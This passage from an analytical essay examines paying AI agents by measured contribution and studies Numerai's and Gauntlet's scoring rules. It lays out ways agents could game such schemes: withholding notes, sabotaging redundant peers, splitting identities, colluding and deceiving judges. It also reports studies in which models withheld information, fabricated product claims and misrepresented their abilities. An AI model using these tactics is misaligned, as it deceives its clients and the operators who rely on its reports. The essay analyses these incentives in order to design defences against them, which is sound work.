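The gap between 30 and 60 disappears if the operator replaces A from the start of the job. The substitute then does the first stage too, so nothing A did affects the comparison. If the substitute reaches 65 this way, A earns 35 with or without notes.

Starting every re-run from the beginning takes more computation, because each one covers the whole job instead of half of it. The difference between runs with and without A is also noisier, because they no longer share a first stage. If luck in each stage adds equally to the variance of the outcome, the variance of the difference doubles. The operator then needs twice as many runs, each twice as long, to get the same precision, which takes four times the computation.

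The operator can also pay for each stage separately. The payment for a stage is the outcome if the substitute takes over just after it, minus the outcome if the substitute takes over just before it.

| | Pay for stage 1 | Pay for stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes notes | 70 − 65 = 5 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 35 |
| A withholds notes | 40 − 65 = −25 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 35 |

A loses in stage 1 whatever it gains in stage 2 by handicapping the substitute. But this requires A's owner to pay the 25. If the operator rounds negative payments up to zero, A again earns 60 by withholding the notes.

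Training methods differ in whether the other agents write new messages after one agent is removed. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replays a recorded conversation up to the removed agent's first turn, then has the other agents write new messages. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent in a finished run and keeps the others' interactions, which may include replies to that agent. If A persuaded C to rely on a test plan in one of A's messages, masking A would leave C referring to a missing plan, which would make A look essential.

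That method also gives the planner credit in proportion to its workers' average credit, counting negative values as zero. Workers who can cover for each other have credits near zero, so a planner could raise its own credit by giving each worker a part of the task that no other worker can do.

Replacing A from the first step of a job doesn't undo its influence on later jobs. If A leaves undocumented code in the client's files, a substitute will struggle with next month's job from the start. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates VCG payments by removing an agent completely from one round of trading, and states that its guarantees don't extend across rounds.

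In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, this later influence belongs to the agent's effect set. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that designers can often estimate only the "primary" part of that set. Omitting the rest may be harmless in training, but when the estimate determines payment, an agent's owner would look for an advantage in the omitted effects.

A client could instead buy the notes separately, but in this example it would have to offer more than the 30 that A earns by withholding them.

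### Choosing a method nobody else can use

An agent can also make itself indispensable by how it chooses to do the work. In *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026), a creator picks one of several ways to produce a result, each relying on different people's contributions. Suppose a coder can use someone else's library, which does the whole job and is worth 100, or write a replacement worth 5. If credit depends only on the method used, the coder gets 0 for using the library and 5 for writing the replacement, and so chooses the worse software.

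Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that this can happen under any rule that meets three conditions: the credits add up to the value produced, people who could not contribute under any method get nothing, and combining overlapping results creates no extra credit. The Shapley value meets all three. They also found a rule that avoids this flaw by dividing the value equally among everyone who could have contributed under some method. The coder would then get 50 for using the library and 2.5 for replacing it. But the library's author would get half even when the coder ignored the library.

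Difference payments needn't add up to the value produced, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They still fail in the same way if the operator's default removes the coder but keeps its choice of method, because the library is worth 100 without the coder. If the default also undoes that choice, and the team would otherwise have had no software, the coder earns 100 for choosing the library and 5 for replacing it.

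### Similar trouble with side-effect penalties

AI safety researchers met this problem when they tried to train agents to complete a task without disturbing anything else. They subtracted a penalty for how far the agent's surroundings ended up from some baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds:

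- **The starting state.** The agent has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.
- **The state if the agent had never acted.** The agent earns its reward for taking a vase off a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had done nothing.
- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest step.** The agent no longer has a reason to put the vase back. But if it places a vase on a belt and the vase breaks several steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline.

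Like the broken vase, A's missing notes are already part of the baseline when the operator brings in the substitute at the midpoint. Krakovna and colleagues handled delayed effects by projecting both states forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and comparing the two futures. Paying A stage by stage works the same way, but with a substitute in place of inaction.

The parallel has limits. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that these baselines serve to constrain behaviour, not to evaluate performance. Many of the penalties also count damage without crediting repairs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objects that the latest-step baseline removes any incentive to undo an earlier effect, even when undoing it would be useful. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping may be penalised because the wind could knock over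 a vase, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. A difference payment counts gains as well as losses, so the agent would earn back the deduction by closing the door.

"Do nothing" can also be a dangerous default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. If pay were measured against doing nothing, any driver would get credit for preventing a crash at every moment, and an agent could earn more by driving where letting go of the wheel would do the most damage. Comparing the agent with another competent driver would avoid this.

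### Withholding information from teammates

An agent is harder to replace if its teammates don't know what it knows. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether models share information when sharing doesn't affect their own revenue. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had tasks worth $10,000 that required four pieces. They were instructed to maximise total revenue.

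A simple script that always shared information completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 and OpenAI's o3 completed 34. In 39% of o3's private reasoning passages, Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it, but they found none in Gemini's.

Yadav and colleagues then had the software request every missing piece automatically, so that agents only had to answer. Three OpenAI models still completed less than 20% of the script's total. When the software answered the requests instead, the same models completed over 90%. They conclude that the models were withholding information. But when agents made their own requests, one of the three models, o3-mini, had answered 95% of them and reached 50% of the script's total. The automatic requests therefore probably made the task harder in some other way, and the evidence for deliberate withholding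 is stronger for o3. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, but it could cost up to $4,000 for a $10,000 task. An explicit instruction to send information on request raised output by 83% without any bonus.

The experiment shows that some models withhold information even when they gain nothing by it. It doesn't show what they would do under difference payments, which could encourage or discourage sharing. When an agent sends a piece of information, its teammate keeps a copy and can pass it on. If the operator calculates the sender's payment by removing the sender only from the current round, earlier sharing lowers that payment. If the operator removes the sender from the first round onward, the sender gets credit for every task that its information made possible.

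Developers can also reward useful messages directly. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), each agent sees part of a table of ratings and needs its teammates' parts to choose the best option. The developers know the whole table, so they can calculate how useful it is to share or request a rating, but few real projects allow such a calculation.

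### Weakening rivals and fallbacks

When A, B and C all work, A earns nothing because B's code would do just as well. If A secretly breaks B's code, the outcome is still 100 but A's pay rises to 100.

When agents are redundant, one can raise its Shapley value by sabotaging another. If A disables B, the total stays at 100 and A's Shapley value rises from 36.67 to 80. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues that Shapley values remove the incentive for sabotage because sabotage shrinks the total available to share, but the total doesn't shrink here because A and B are redundant.

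Replaying the job from the first step without A removes this incentive too, because B's code is intact in the replay. But it doesn't help if A drove B off the platform before the job began, for example with false complaints.

The experimental evidence is more about hostile talk than sabotage. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models debating under extreme competitive pressure exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their peers, and the debates produced worse results.

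### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose C's owner registers two agents, one that writes the tests and one that runs them. If either is missing, the software is untested and worth 60, so each agent earns 40. The owner now receives 80 for work that used to earn 40. Splitting a coder into two interchangeable copies has the opposite effect, because neither copy adds anything while the other is present.

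Shapley payments keep the total at 100, but they reward both tricks:

| What the owner registers | Difference payments | Shapley payments |
|---|---|---|
| C, working with A | 40 | 20 |
| Two essential halves of C, working with A | 80 | 26.67 |
| A, working with B and C | 0 | 36.67 |
| A and a copy of A, working with B and C | 0 | 46.67 |

Auction theorists call this false-name bidding. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods. One bidder values each good at 7, and a rival will pay 12, but only for the pair. Under one name, the first bidder wins both and pays 12, the value that the rival loses. If the bidder instead uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, each name pays the rival's 12 minus the other name's 7, which is 5, or 10 in total.

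Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of several goods can always give them to the bidders who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best policy. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, a rule that prevents false-name bidding achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value in the worst case, where m is the number of items. With nine items, that is 20%. The same paper shows that a false-name bid can leave the bidder worse off.

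VCG is safe from false names if value is submodular across bidders. Difference payments are likewise safe if value is submodular across agents, because the contributions of an agent's two halves then add up to no more than the contribution of the whole agent. If both halves are essential to the outcome, their contributions add up to more than the whole agent's.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that VCG is also safe when the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular in the goods. It isn't enough for each bidder's own valuation to be submodular.

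An entry fee can't solve the problem in C's case. The second identity brings in another 40, so the fee would have to exceed 40 to deter it, but an honest owner of C makes only 30 before the fee and would leave. The operator could instead remove all of an owner's agents together, so that C's owner would receive 100 − 60 = 40 however many identities it used, but the operator would have to know which agents have the same owner.

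### Agreements between owners

Two owners can get the same effect by colluding. Under VCG, A's owner receives 20 because B could do the same work for 20. If B's owner agrees to stay out, A's owner receives 90 and makes a profit of 70, which the two can share.

B's owner has no reason to break the agreement, because A's owner still reports the true cost of 20. If B entered and won the job, its owner would receive only 20, which just covers its cost. If the client instead paid the winning owner's asking price, A's owner would ask for nearly 90, and B's owner could make a profit of 65 by breaking the agreement and asking for 85. *Bidder collusion* (2006) proves a version of this for auctions. Cartels that can't control their members' bids can eliminate competition among themselves when the winner pays the second-highest bid, but not when the winner pays its own bid.

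Even agents that would otherwise lose can profit from an agreement. Suppose two agents can produce an outcome of 100 together at a cost of 40 each, while a third can produce it alone for 50, so the platform should hire the third. If the first two owners both report costs of zero, VCG hires their agents and pays each owner 100 − 50 = 50, for a profit of 10 each. The job now costs 80 instead of 50. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, by Ausubel and Milgrom, describes the same strategy among buyers of radio licences and shows that a single bidder using two names can do it too. The paper traces this weakness to complementary goods. The weakness disappears when every bidder treats the goods as substitutes.

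A platform can keep its own fallback to limit what a cartel gains. If the platform could run its own coder for 30, VCG would never pay A's owner more than 30. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that their market offers no protection against groups of agents that coordinate their reports.

Researchers report that language models setting prices kept them above the competitive level in several experiments. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cautions that most of these experiments measured only prices, quantities or profits. To show that a cartel exists, an experiment would have to test whether the other agents would punish one that cut its price. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that models tend to cooperate rather than settle into a Nash equilibrium in repeated games where both sides can gain, though the results depended on the prompt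 and the model. A client would welcome cooperation between A and C, but not between A and B.

### Exploiting errors in the score

If a judge overrates every version of the software by 10, the error cancels in the subtraction. An error that the agent causes does not cancel, because it appears only in the run with the agent. If A falsely describes its code as secure and the judge raises the score by 15 as a result, A's pay rises by 15.

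Agents do make such claims when competing for sales. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, they fabricated product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to be honest. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. They learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

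The platform in the listing experiment couldn't check the claims and received only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, and therefore its sales, by an amount proportional to

(1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

where r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. There is no penalty when the complaint rate is below 7.5%, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The penalty grows with reputation because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each false claim leads to fewer complaints.

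Fabrication fell sharply when the platform combined this penalty with a note suggesting that the agent reconsider its behaviour, sent after its reputation had dropped. Agents whose reputation never dropped kept fabricating. An operator who pays for measured contribution could similarly hold back part of each payment until customers have used the work, and deduct from it if they complain more than usual.

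## Two platforms that pay for measured contribution

Numerai, a hedge fund, pays outsiders for stock predictions that improve its combined forecast. Gauntlet, a payment scheme on the Bittensor blockchain network, has paid outsiders for updates that improve a language model in training. Both use a form of difference payment, but they measure contributions against different baselines, so they need different defences against people who try to earn money without helping.

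### Numerai's first attempts to measure contribution

Numerai combines predictions from thousands of models into one forecast, the Meta Model, and trades on it. As Numerai's *Staking* explains, owners can stake the firm's own token, NMR, on each model. The stake sets the model's weight in the Meta Model, so a model without one has no influence. A positive score earns the owner more NMR, and after a negative score Numerai destroys part of the stake. Because owners lose money on bad scores as well as gaining it on good ones, good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many rounds.

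Paying for accuracy is simplest, but an accurate model may add nothing to the forecast, or nothing the fund can use. In 2022 Numerai introduced True Contribution to measure a model's effect on the fund's returns. The first version was an ordinary difference reward. Numerai left out each participant in turn, rebuilt the Meta Model and the portfolio, and compared the returns. Participants with small stakes always scored about zero, however good their predictions were, because removing them hardly changed anything. Scores also depended on what the fund already owned, because the fund limits how much it trades at once.

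Numerai therefore switched to asking how much returns would change if a model's stake rose very slightly. If R is the portfolio's return and s_i is the stake on model i, this is the derivative

TC_i = ∂R/∂s_i

Two models with identical predictions now got the same score whatever their stakes, and one calculation covered all participants. Numerai repeated the calculation 100 times, each time with a random half of the stakes set to zero, and averaged the answers to steady the result. It also used a hypothetical portfolio built from scratch, so past holdings no longer affected the result.

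This was a careful measure of contribution, but participants couldn't calculate it themselves. It depended on the settings of Numerai's portfolio software, which differed between its two funds and sometimes changed. Numerai called it a "blackbox" and noted that even the size of the funds affected it. The scores were also much less stable than accuracy scores.

Payment for True Contribution was also optional, which defeated its purpose. Many owners with large stakes chose to be paid for accuracy alone, and some earned money while their models persistently hurt the fund. The average return on stakes was 30.65% over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund did poorly. Numerai decided to make payment for contribution compulsory and said it hoped fewer people would stake as a result.

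### Scoring what the combined model lacks

In January 2024 Numerai replaced True Contribution with Meta Model Contribution (MMC), a score it had used before. MMC measures how a slightly larger stake would change the Meta Model's accuracy, rather than the portfolio's returns. Participants can calculate it themselves, and Numerai reported that its own performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC.

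Let p be a model's predictions, m the Meta Model's predictions and y the target, which is a measure of how n stocks went on to perform relative to one another. Numerai converts p and m to ranks and rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is the correlation between p and m, then

MMC = (1/n) Σ y_k (p_k − r·m_k)

where the sum covers every stock k. The bracket removes the part of the model's predictions that the Meta Model already contains. Multiplying what remains by the target shows whether it points the right way.

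Suppose four stocks have target values of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The Meta Model correctly predicts that the first two will do better than the last two, but doesn't distinguish within each pair, so its predictions are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Accuracy here is the average of prediction times target, and the example skips the conversion to ranks.

| Model | Predictions | Accuracy | What remains | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
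| Copy of the Meta Model | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Original | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.00 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| Blend | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 2.12 | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Misleading | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71, −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71 |

The copy is twice as accurate as the original model but contributes nothing, because a larger stake on it would leave the Meta Model's predictions unchanged. The original model correctly separates the stocks within each pair. The misleading model has positive accuracy, but everything it would add is wrong. Its owner would earn money if paid for accuracy and lose money if paid for contribution.

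MMC measures the effect of a small change in a model's stake, which can differ from the effect of removing the model. If the Meta Model included the original model at half the weight of everything else, its predictions would be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, exactly proportional to the target. No change in anyone's stake could then improve it, so the original model's MMC would fall to zero, although removing the model would make the forecast worse. MMC therefore rewards improvements that the Meta Model has not yet fully incorporated, and nobody would earn anything for contribution if Numerai weighted every model perfectly.

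Numerai had planned to pay for MMC alone but kept a smaller payment for accuracy. That payment gives owners of useful, fully absorbed models some income, but it also means a copy still earns money.

### Payouts since 2024

Numerai multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the return on the stake. It raised both weights in January (Numerai, 2026), and its staking documentation lists the changes that followed.

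| Rounds starting from | Weight on accuracy | Weight on contribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 November 2026 (planned) | 8 | 32 | 4 |

Since August, each round has put much less of a participant's money at risk, so that month's jump doesn't mean Numerai became several times more generous. Before then, one stake could back up to 24 overlapping rounds at once. Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?* describes the new system, in which each round requires its own stake and a participant has to spread the same money over 64 rounds. Numerai also began scoring predictions over 60 days, and it planned to replace both scores in November with newer versions called NCORR and NMMC.

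Suppose an owner stakes 10 NMR on a copy of the Meta Model, which scores 0.02 for accuracy and 0 for contribution. Under the weights planned for November, the return would be 8 × 0.02 = 16%, or 1.6 NMR. A model with the same accuracy and a contribution of 0.01 would earn 48%, or 4.8 NMR.

The November plan would also let an owner gain up to 200% of a round's stake but lose no more than 100%, which could let owners earn money without contributing. An owner could stake 10 NMR on a model and another 10 on its exact opposite. The payments would normally cancel, but if one model's return were 150%, the owner would gain 15 NMR on it and lose only 10 on the other. This works only when a return exceeds 100%, so its value depends on how often scores are that extreme.

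Numerai also planned to start cutting the positive payouts of models whose predictions change a lot between submissions in mid-November. It gives the formula for its other stock tournament, Signals, where a model with a "churn" of 0.2 keeps about 54% of its payout and one with a churn of 0.3 keeps 24%.

In 2025 Numerai changed the scoring of its Signals tournament because the combined Signals model was not adding to the main Meta Model. Owners can improve the model they are paid to improve without helping the fund if the fund already gets the same information elsewhere.

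Numerai paid $254,137 worth of NMR in December 2025 and, according to its September 2026 update, $356,930 in August 2026. These sums are modest for a fund with about $700 million under management.

### AI agents as participants

Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026) describes the platform as "built for AI agents". Numerai publishes instruction files that let an agent run hours of research by itself, and a software connection that lets it create models, upload predictions and retrieve scores. Numerai expects some agents to do all of this, and to stake, without a person involved.

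NumeraiAgentBench's *Activity Feed* (2026) followed two versions of the coding agent Claude Code through rounds in April and May. One ran in a continuous loop and gradually combined 2,449 models, and the combined predictions had a correlation of 0.100 with the target on validation data. The other combined seven models and reached 0.086. The feed records validation scores and submissions but not earnings, and Numerai warns participants that validation scores are easy to overfit.

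Getting predictions accepted was a more basic difficulty. The seven-model agent's submissions failed verification ten rounds in a row. The agent in the loop submitted successfully in most of the rounds reported for it, but it once missed the staking deadline because the software running it had gone down.

The agent with fewer models also had persistently negative scores for its contribution relative to Numerai's own benchmark models. It tried to fix this by subtracting part of the Meta Model from its predictions, which cut their correlation with the Meta Model from about 0.37 to 0.20. This wouldn't fix a negative MMC, because the formula already removes whatever a model shares with the Meta Model. What remains would be just as wrong as before, and would count for more after rescaling. The effect on the benchmark score is less predictable, since that score removes a different set of predictions,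 but in both cases subtraction doesn't add the new information an agent needs to contribute.

### How Gauntlet scores a training update

Gauntlet pays people to train one language model together over the internet. In each round, every participant, or peer, downloads the same model, trains it on some text and publishes a compressed list of proposed changes to its weights. A validator, which is a computer that checks the peers' work, scores these updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the basic score for peer p as

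LossScore_p = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ_p, D)

Here θ is the current model's weights, Δ_p is the peer's update, D is a random sample of training text, and L is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. β sets how far the validator moves the weights in the direction of the update. If the loss is 3.000 without the update and 2.998 with it, the LossScore is 0.002. Lidin and colleagues kept β below the step size used in training, because large steps based on a single peer's update often raised the loss and produced inconsistent rankings.

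This is a difference reward in which the default is no update from anyone, because the validator adds each peer's update to the old model without the other peers' updates.

LossScores are too noisy to pay on directly. A peer that works the same way in neighbouring rounds can get very different scores, and the validators in the first large run could compare only five peers per round. The order of the scores within a round was more informative, because peers that had processed more data tended to score higher. The validator therefore ranks the peers it has tested and uses the ranking to update a long-running rating for each one, much as a league does for players who don't all meet every week.

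The rating makes good use of few tests, but it ignores how large each contribution is. A peer that consistently lowers the loss by slightly more than its rivals could earn about the same rating as one that lowers it by much more. Gauntlet's payments are therefore closer to prizes for relative contribution than to payments for each peer's measured value.

### Copies, duplicates and split identities

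Peers publish their updates where other peers can read them, so a peer could copy a good update just before the deadline. The copy would lower the loss exactly as much as the original and get the same LossScore. One person could also register several times and submit the same update under each name.

Gauntlet's defence is to assign each peer its own portion of text every round. The validator measures how much the update improves the model on that text and on other, random text. A peer that trained on its assigned text should usually help more there. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average:

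μ_p ← γμ_p + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest peer passes this test nine times in ten, its μ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copier never trained on its assigned text, so it should pass about half the time and have a μ close to 0. The validator multiplies μ by the peer's rating, which removes most of the copier's score.

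It also lowers μ by a quarter whenever a peer fails a quick check, such as whether it submitted on time or kept its copy of the model up to date. These checks need little computation, so the validator can run them on many more peers.

Gauntlet then divides a fixed flow of tokens among the peers. It subtracts the lowest score in the group from each peer's score, squares the results and pays in proportion to the squares. Squaring is meant to stop an owner from splitting hardware among many weak identities.

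Suppose an owner has ten graphics processors. If the owner registers them as ten peers that each score 1 after the subtraction, the squared scores add up to 10. If the processors work together as one peer that scores 4, the squared score is 16, so the owner does better with a single identity. With payments proportional to the unsquared scores, the ten peers would have earned 10 and the single peer 4. But squaring favours the single peer only if its score is more than √10, or about 3.2, times that of each small peer.

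An owner with two identities may still be able to get around the two defences by training one strong update on both assigned portions of text and submitting a slightly different version under each name. Each version would probably pass the assigned-text test and earn the square of the stronger score. Lidin and colleagues didn't simulate this. Their simulations showed that the rating rises for a peer that trains on twice as much data and falls for one whose model is three steps behind.

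The rest of Bittensor also affects what a peer receives. The network can combine scores from several validators, giving more weight to those with larger stakes. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied 64 of its subnets, which are separate markets with their own tasks and scoring rules, up to February 2025. Among participants whose work is scored, the correlation between reward and stake was mostly between 0.50 and 0.80, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 for reward and performance score. The network changed its rules just after this period, so the figures may not describe Gauntlet, but they show that a good measure of contribution doesn't guarantee that pay will match it.

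### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds, in a run that anyone could join. In each round, the system combined the updates of the 15 top-scoring peers with equal weight. The researchers compared the result with a conventional run that used the same number of workers and a standard amount of data per worker.

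The Gauntlet model and the conventional model both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The Gauntlet model scored 71.4% on PIQA and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, compared with 71.9% and 58.9% for the conventional model. The Gauntlet model's loss fell faster during the first half of training, which Lidin and colleagues took as a sign that the payments had encouraged peers to process more data or improve their methods. That is plausible, but the payments may have bought extra computation without making it more efficient. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the Gauntlet run used between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

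In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) then used Gauntlet to train a model 60 times as large on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates, with a limit of 20. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. The validator gave a peer a negative score if its update helped more on random text than on its assigned text, and it rescaled unusually large updates so that no peer could dominate.

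Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens in a data centre. LLaMA-2-70B did better on HellaSwag, with 84.3% against 80.6%. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. The run was a clear success as a test of open participation, but it is weaker evidence for LossScore because nobody ran the same training with a simpler payment rule, such as equal pay for every update that passed the quick checks.

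### Why the defences differ

Suppose two peers submit the same update, which lowers the loss by 0.01. Gauntlet averages the updates it selects, so using both updates changes the model as much as using one. Each peer has a LossScore of 0.01, so the scores add up to twice the improvement. If Gauntlet instead scored each peer by the effect of a small change in its weight in the final average, as Numerai does, both would get zero.

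In the software example, Gauntlet's rule would pay each agent what it could produce alone, so A and B would get 60 each and C would get nothing. Numerai's approach would pay A and B nothing when both were working.

This is why Gauntlet needs a separate test for copies and Numerai doesn't. A copy of Numerai's Meta Model automatically scores zero for contribution. Splitting a stake among identical models is also harmless at Numerai, because identical predictions get identical scores and the payment is proportional to the stake. In the forum discussion of the new staking system, one participant described spreading three models over nine slots, each with its own stake. This made it easier to move money between models but wouldn't have earned more for the same total stake.

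Gauntlet probably couldn't adopt Numerai's rule, though. Its honest peers all train on similar text and send similar updates, so giving any one of them a little more weight would hardly change the result. They are valuable as a group because averaging many updates removes errors in the individual ones. A rule that paid each peer only for how much it changed the final average would pay honest peers almost nothing for expensive computation. Numerai can be stricter because it wants predictions that differ from those it already has, and an extra prediction costs much less to produce than a round of training on eight B200s.

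Scoring each update alone is also a reasonable approximation when updates are small, because the effect of a small enough step on the loss barely depends on the other small steps taken at the same time. LossScore can't detect whether an update adds new data to the average or merely repeats another peer's update, but the assigned-text test can.

### Paying only the winner

Another part of Bittensor, Subnet 9, used to pay for whole models. Each participant trained one separately, and whoever had the best model took the reward. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that these "winner-takes-all" rewards encouraged participants to hoard their models. An owner who shared a model early would give rivals a better starting point and might then earn nothing. Gauntlet's peers have less reason to hoard, since an update can earn money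 only in the round they made it for.

IOTA, the replacement, splits one model among many participants, each of which trains a few layers. At least in its first version, it pays for each completed backward pass, the calculation of how a participant's layers should change, so it doesn't pay for measured contribution either. Validators check the work by secretly choosing a participant and repeating what it did. This gives a reliable record of effort, but participants have to follow the prescribed method exactly, so they can't earn more by finding a better one.

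Quinque and colleagues also proposed a measure of contribution, called CLASP, but left it out of the first release. The system would send each piece of training text through a random participant in every layer and record the loss at the end. A participant's score would be the average loss on the text it handled. In a simulation with five layers of five participants, the scores clearly identified the participants who corrupted their work. Honest participants in the same layer as a saboteur also scored better than honest participants elsewhere, because any text they handled had avoided the saboteur in that layer. CLASP in effect compares each participant with its possible substitutes in the same layer, so a participant's score depends on how good those substitutes are.

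Subnet 3, where Gauntlet ran, now pays only the winner. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The company accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control over a supposedly decentralised system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied some of the allegations, The Block reported the next day in *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The dispute was about governance, not how Gauntlet measured contributions. TAO Daily, a trade publication, reports that a developer known as Const rebuilt the subnet four days later under the name Teutonic. Challengers now submit whole models, and the model with the lowest loss on 10,000 samples wins. Subnet 9's experience suggests that hoarding could return.

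### What makes these contributions measurable

Numerai and Gauntlet both use a numerical outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. Numerai uses stock prices, and Gauntlet uses the loss on a sample of text. But a client who receives a report or a piece of software usually has to judge its value, and the agents that produced it can influence that judgement.

Recomputing the outcome also takes little work. Numerai can calculate MMC with a few lines of arithmetic, and Gauntlet's validator only has to run the model on a small sample of text with and without an update. Neither has to predict how other participants would have behaved, because each prediction or update is a finished list of numbers that stays the same when another is removed. By contrast, removing one language-model agent from a conversation may change what the other agents write from that point on.

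Both platforms have many contributors doing the same job. Numerai can average their predictions, and Gauntlet can rank their updates and replace a peer that drops out. In a team with one coder and one tester, the agents' work can't be compared this way because neither agent's work can replace the other's.
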